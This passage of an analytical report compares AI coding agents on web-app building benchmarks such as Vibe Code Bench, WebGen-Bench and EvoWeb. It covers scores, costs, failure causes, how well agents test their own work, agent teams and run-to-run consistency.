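|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 24 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 min |
| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 | 3 min |

Muse Ember now performs better for five cents than GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model of early 2026, did for $11.91, even though the rule for passing a test has become stricter. GPT-5.3-Codex also took 76 minutes per app.

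Claude Fable 5.2 scores 4 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol but costs almost seven times as much. The $19 difference would pay for 19 minutes of work by a programmer who charges $60 an hour, so the more expensive model is the better choice for that programmer if it saves more repair time than that. Someone who only wants to try out an idea has little reason to pay more.

Higher cost or token use doesn't guarantee a good score. Qwen 4 Max costs $41.40 per app and ranks 18th. GLM 5.3 Flash processed 146 million tokens per app, more than any other model with a listed figure, and scored 19.4%.

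### Open-weight and closed models

In early 2026, closed models were far ahead of open-weight models. The best open-weight model on Vibe Code Bench was GLM-5, with 23.4%. On ViBench, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 46% of the tasks correctly on the first try, while no open-weight model exceeded 12%. The gap was much smaller on older benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 was 2.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench but 42.7 points behind on Vibe Code Bench.

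Some of the open-weight models couldn't process images of the pages they built, but this explains only part of the gap between them and the closed models. When Tran and colleagues turned off vision for three closed models on 20 apps, all three still outperformed the open-weight models.

Later results show a much smaller gap between closed and open-weight models on some benchmarks. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models on *WebGen-Bench* and on WebRISE, which checks how a page responds to a series of actions. The table compares a leading closed model with a leading open-weight one on each benchmark. It lists Kimi K3 as open-weight because its maker, Moonshot, usually publishes its models' weights.

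| Benchmark | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench, early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 61.8% | GLM-5, 23.4% |
| *WebGen-Bench*, October | Claude Opus 4.7, 55.3% | Kimi K2.6, 31.2% |
| WebRISE, October | GPT-6 Astra, 66.4 | GLM-5.3, 63.8 |
| *EvoWeb*, October (scale from 0 to 1) | Claude Fable 5, 0.694 | Kimi K3, 0.684 |
| JoyFrontBench, November | GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.7% | Kimi K3, 56.7% |
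| Vibe Code Bench, December | Claude Fable 5.2, 83.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71.5% |

The gap on Vibe Code Bench may be smaller than the 12 points in the last row. MiniMax-M4 scores 76.4% and the 1017 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 74.6%. MiniMax and DeepSeek have both released open-weight models before, but the leaderboard doesn't mark which models are open.

Open-weight models do best on frontends. In WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues found that the open-weight Kimi K3 met users' requirements better than any of the other 16 models, although Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall. Open-weight models still lag on full-stack apps, and none of those tested in ViBench 2.0 produced a fully working product.

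Model rankings also depend on the setup. On WebRISE, GLM-5.3 beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 13 points, but on WebGen-Bench it trails by 29. Models write a single HTML page for WebRISE, while for WebGen-Bench they build a whole project in the Bolt.diy harness. Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer closed model, is 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.7 on WebGen-Bench, so Bolt.diy may suit some models better than others. Qiao and colleagues saw a ranking reverse between harnesses in JoyFrontBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 by almost 16 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 2 in OpenCode.

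### Where builds fail

Tran and colleagues classified the test cases that failed on apps that had started:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A feature in the specification is missing | 46.7% |
| Registration, login or user roles don't work | 20.4% |
| The app blocks a valid action | 14.8% |
| Something doesn't display, or the tester can't reach a page | 6.0% |
| The app stores or processes data incorrectly | 1.9% |
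| Other | 10.2% |

The third row is mostly about Row-Level Security, the database rules that specify who may read or change each record. If an agent makes one of these rules too strict, a driver in the parking app might click "Reserve" and get an error because the database refuses the new record.

These shares are percentages of failed tests, not of faults, so a broken login counts much more than a wrong total because it makes more tests fail. The categories also depend on what a browser agent can see. If an app accepts a comment but never stores it, the agent finds no comment and may report a missing feature. This could be one reason data faults look so rare.

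Apps tended to score close to zero or close to full marks. Among the five best models, 12.8% of apps scored zero and the average score was 56%. Among the five worst, 73.2% scored zero and the average was 9%. Excluding the zeros, the averages were 64% and 35%. If the worst five had produced as few zeros as the best five, with their other apps still averaging 35%, their overall average would have been about 30%. If they had kept all their zeros but their other apps had averaged 64%, it would have been only 17%. This supports Tran and colleagues' conclusion that better models score higher mainly because they avoid complete failures.

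Agents scored much lower on apps that needed both payment and email services. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on apps that needed no outside services and 29.6% on those that needed both. The average for all 16 models fell from 34.2% to 13.5%. But only seven apps needed both services, and an app that takes payments probably also has more user roles and more data to keep consistent. To isolate the effect of payments, an evaluator would need two versions of the same specification, one with payments and one without. The overall scores on the December leaderboard don't show whether the difference is still as large.

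A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), found similar problems in software that teams of agents built from scratch. Missing features account for 23.8% of failed checks, incomplete logic and edge cases for 32.2%, and login and permissions for 11.9%. In a typical failure, deleting an account ends the user's session but leaves their messages in place. Missing features haven't necessarily become less common, because Tran and colleagues had no category for incomplete logic and may have counted some of these faults as missing features. In both studies, though, most failures with a known cause come from missing or unfinished functions, and login and permissions are a frequent problem.

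In JoyFrontBench, too, apps often fail because they are unfinished. An app may accept invalid input, for example, or update one view but not another that depends on it. Strong agents now rarely fail to build an app that starts. In WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues could deploy 360 of the 369 apps that Claude Opus 5 built.

### Whether self-testing helps

A developer would find many of these faults by trying the site before handing it over. Agents can do the same, and those that do it more tend to score higher. Across the 16 models in the early 2026 study, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of browser actions per app, but only 0.09 with the number of file edits.

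GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per app and scored 53.5%, while the related model GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%. GPT-5.2 also built six perfect apps, compared with one by GPT-5.2-Codex. Tran and colleagues attribute this gap to self-testing, but their data can't establish that it is the cause.

The correlation between browser use and score may not mean that testing helps, mainly because a model has to get its app running before it can click through it. Better builders have more to test, and would use the browser more even if testing didn't help them. Models also differ in many other ways that affect both browser use and score. The correlation remains 0.72 after adjusting for build time, so longer builds don't explain it, but this adjustment doesn't account for differences in ability. With only 16 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.90.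 GLM-5 made 12.1% of its tool calls in the browser, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's 13.2%, but scored 38 points lower.

A more informative experiment would use one model and vary only its opportunity to test. The vision experiment comes close, because an agent that can't see the page can't test it as well. Without vision, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, but Claude Opus 4.6's score hardly changed.

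Meng and colleagues tested whether reviewing its own code helps a model. They had models write a page, criticize the code and then revise it, without running anything in between. On *WebGen-Bench*, this raised the score of a 9-billion-parameter model from 23.5% to 31.1%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter model from 29.8% to 38.1%. The models themselves did not change, so the gains came from the extra work. But these are small models, and a strong agent may already catch whatever such a review would find.

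Feedback from reliable tests can help too. In ICAE-Bench, ready-to-run example tests raised one agent's score, and Peng and colleagues attributed the gain more to immediate feedback than to additional requirements. The agent did not write those tests, and the benefit of self-testing depends on how good an agent's own tests are.

### How good agents' own tests are

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, evaluated agents on 165 open-source command-line programs. For each program, they wrote a detailed specification and made an average of 74 faulty copies, each violating one requirement. Agents then used the specification to build the program and, in a separate task, to write a test suite without having a program to try it on.

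| Model | Reference tests its program passes | Its own tests that accept the correct program | Faulty copies its tests catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 74.1% | 19.3% |

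On average, the agents' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, but even the best test suite caught only 55.5% of the faulty copies. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify.

The agents' tests were mostly correct but left too much out. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. For example, one program can search several files at once, but a faulty copy ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol's test searched only one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5's searched two and caught it. In another case, a faulty copy produces a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5 checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so the faulty copy passed. A test of the FlowTide form that accepts any message below the email field would have the same weakness.

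When GPT-5.6 Sol could also try out the correct program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications don't explain the missed faults. Combining test suites from several models helps a little. Those by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together caught 59% of all faults, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone.

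The 82% and the 55.5% aren't directly comparable, because Egashira and colleagues designed the faults to be hard to find, and 73% of them are each caught by exactly one reference test. An agent would notice a broken login page much more easily. But most of the faults left in a nearly finished site are likely to be subtle. If four remain and the agent has a 55.5% chance of catching each, it will catch all four only about 9% of the time.

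Agents' tests can also reject correct work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of software repositories, had four models write test suites from a specification. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the correct human-written implementation. This can happen even with the high share of valid tests in TestSuiteBench, because one wrong test makes a suite reject a correct program. If 95% of tests are valid and errors are independent, a suite of 12 tests will be entirely valid only 54% of the time. An agent that relies on a suite with a wrong test may change a feature that already works.

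Incomplete testing is so common that it hardly distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents worked on visual software with access to both the code and the screen. Their testing had gaps in 82 of 84 failed attempts and 36 of 41 successful ones.

### Agent teams and higher effort

A customer can pay for several agents or for more reasoning instead of having one agent check its own work. Vals AI tested both options in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built the same 50 apps alone and as the lead of a team, at medium and maximum effort. Each of these eight setups built every app once. A lead could give work to up to five other agents at once, and both leads had the same short instruction to divide the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then combine and check the results.

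| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Average cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
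| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

Only one of the four differences between a team and a single agent was statistically significant. At medium effort, the GPT-6 Sol team scored 7.3 points higher than the single agent, with a 95% range from 2.3 to 12.4 (p = 0.005). This result is still significant when the usual 0.05 threshold is lowered to 0.0125 to account for the four comparisons. The other differences ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points and could be due to chance.

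For GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort raised the single agent's score by 11.4 points and added $3.60 to the cost of each app. The medium-effort team got almost two thirds of that gain for about half the added cost, and took no longer than the single agent. A customer in a hurry might therefore prefer the team, but higher effort is the better option to try first for the best result.

For Claude Opus 5.5, neither option clearly helped. Its maximum-effort team cost 30 times as much as the single agent at medium effort and scored 1.7 points higher. The single agent already scored 91.5%, which left little room for improvement. Some of the remaining failures may also have been unavoidable, because the tests still included faulty steps that Vals AI corrected in November.

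The two models also organized their teams differently. GPT-6 Sol's lead divided the app among agents that worked in parallel, then tested the result itself. Claude Opus 5.5's lead usually wrote down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, which took longer. Agreeing on this first is useful because *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* describes cases where one agent breaks the agreed interface and causes another agent's correct work to fail. But most of the extra cost of using more agents comes from each one reprocessing the specification and its own working notes with every model call.

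### Prototypes and finished products

The results are very good for someone who wants a prototype from a written brief. The leading agents pass about 80% of Vibe Code Bench's test cases under a rule that allows no failed steps, in less than an hour and in some cases for a few dollars. In JoyFrontBench, five models averaged 87.7% on individual tasks in OpenHands. A person who tries a site built by one of these agents will usually find most of what they asked for, and can request corrections for the rest.

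Agents score much lower on measures of whether the whole site works. In JoyFrontBench, an app succeeds only if it starts and passes every core task, which means meeting all of each task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. Only 51.5% of the apps succeeded. On the public problems, almost a third of the failed apps had an average task score of at least 90%, so an app can score well on average and still have a fault that keeps the user from reaching the main goal. In ViBench 2.0, where products grow over many requests, even the strongest models deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

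*EvoWeb* helps explain why growing products are difficult for agents. It has 32 web apps with ten requests each. After each follow-up request, a browser agent runs three tests of the new feature, one of how it works with an earlier feature, and one of an earlier request. All else being equal, scores were lowest on the tests of features working together. Runtime errors also became more frequent as requests accumulated, although most models rarely produced an app that didn't build.

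*EvoWeb* computes its overall score on the assumption that disappointed users may give up. Each user has a tolerance between 0 and 1 and leaves after the first request that scores below it. All later requests count as zero, and the final score is the average over all tolerances. Suppose an app scores 0.6 on the first of two requests and 1.0 on the second. Users with a tolerance of up to 0.6 stay and get an average of 0.8, while stricter users leave and get 0.3. The final score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the app had scored 1.0 first and 0.6 second, every user would have stayed for both requests and the final score would be 0.80. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score of the 14 models, at 0.694, so many users would be seriously disappointed at some point even with the best model.

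Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Qiao and colleagues had each model build every test problem three times. On average, 48.6% of the problems had both successful and failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 have almost the same overall success rate, but they differ in consistency:

| Model | Successful apps | All three attempts succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 40.0% | 77.1% |
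| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

If every attempt by Kimi K3 had the same 56.7% chance of success, all three attempts would succeed on 18% of the problems, which is close to the measured 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol is more predictable, since it succeeds every time on some problems and never on others. Some of the variation between attempts may come from the grader, which judged each one separately. Kimi K3 is the better choice for a customer who can order three versions and test them all, while GPT-5.6 Sol suits someone who needs the same kind of app to work every time.
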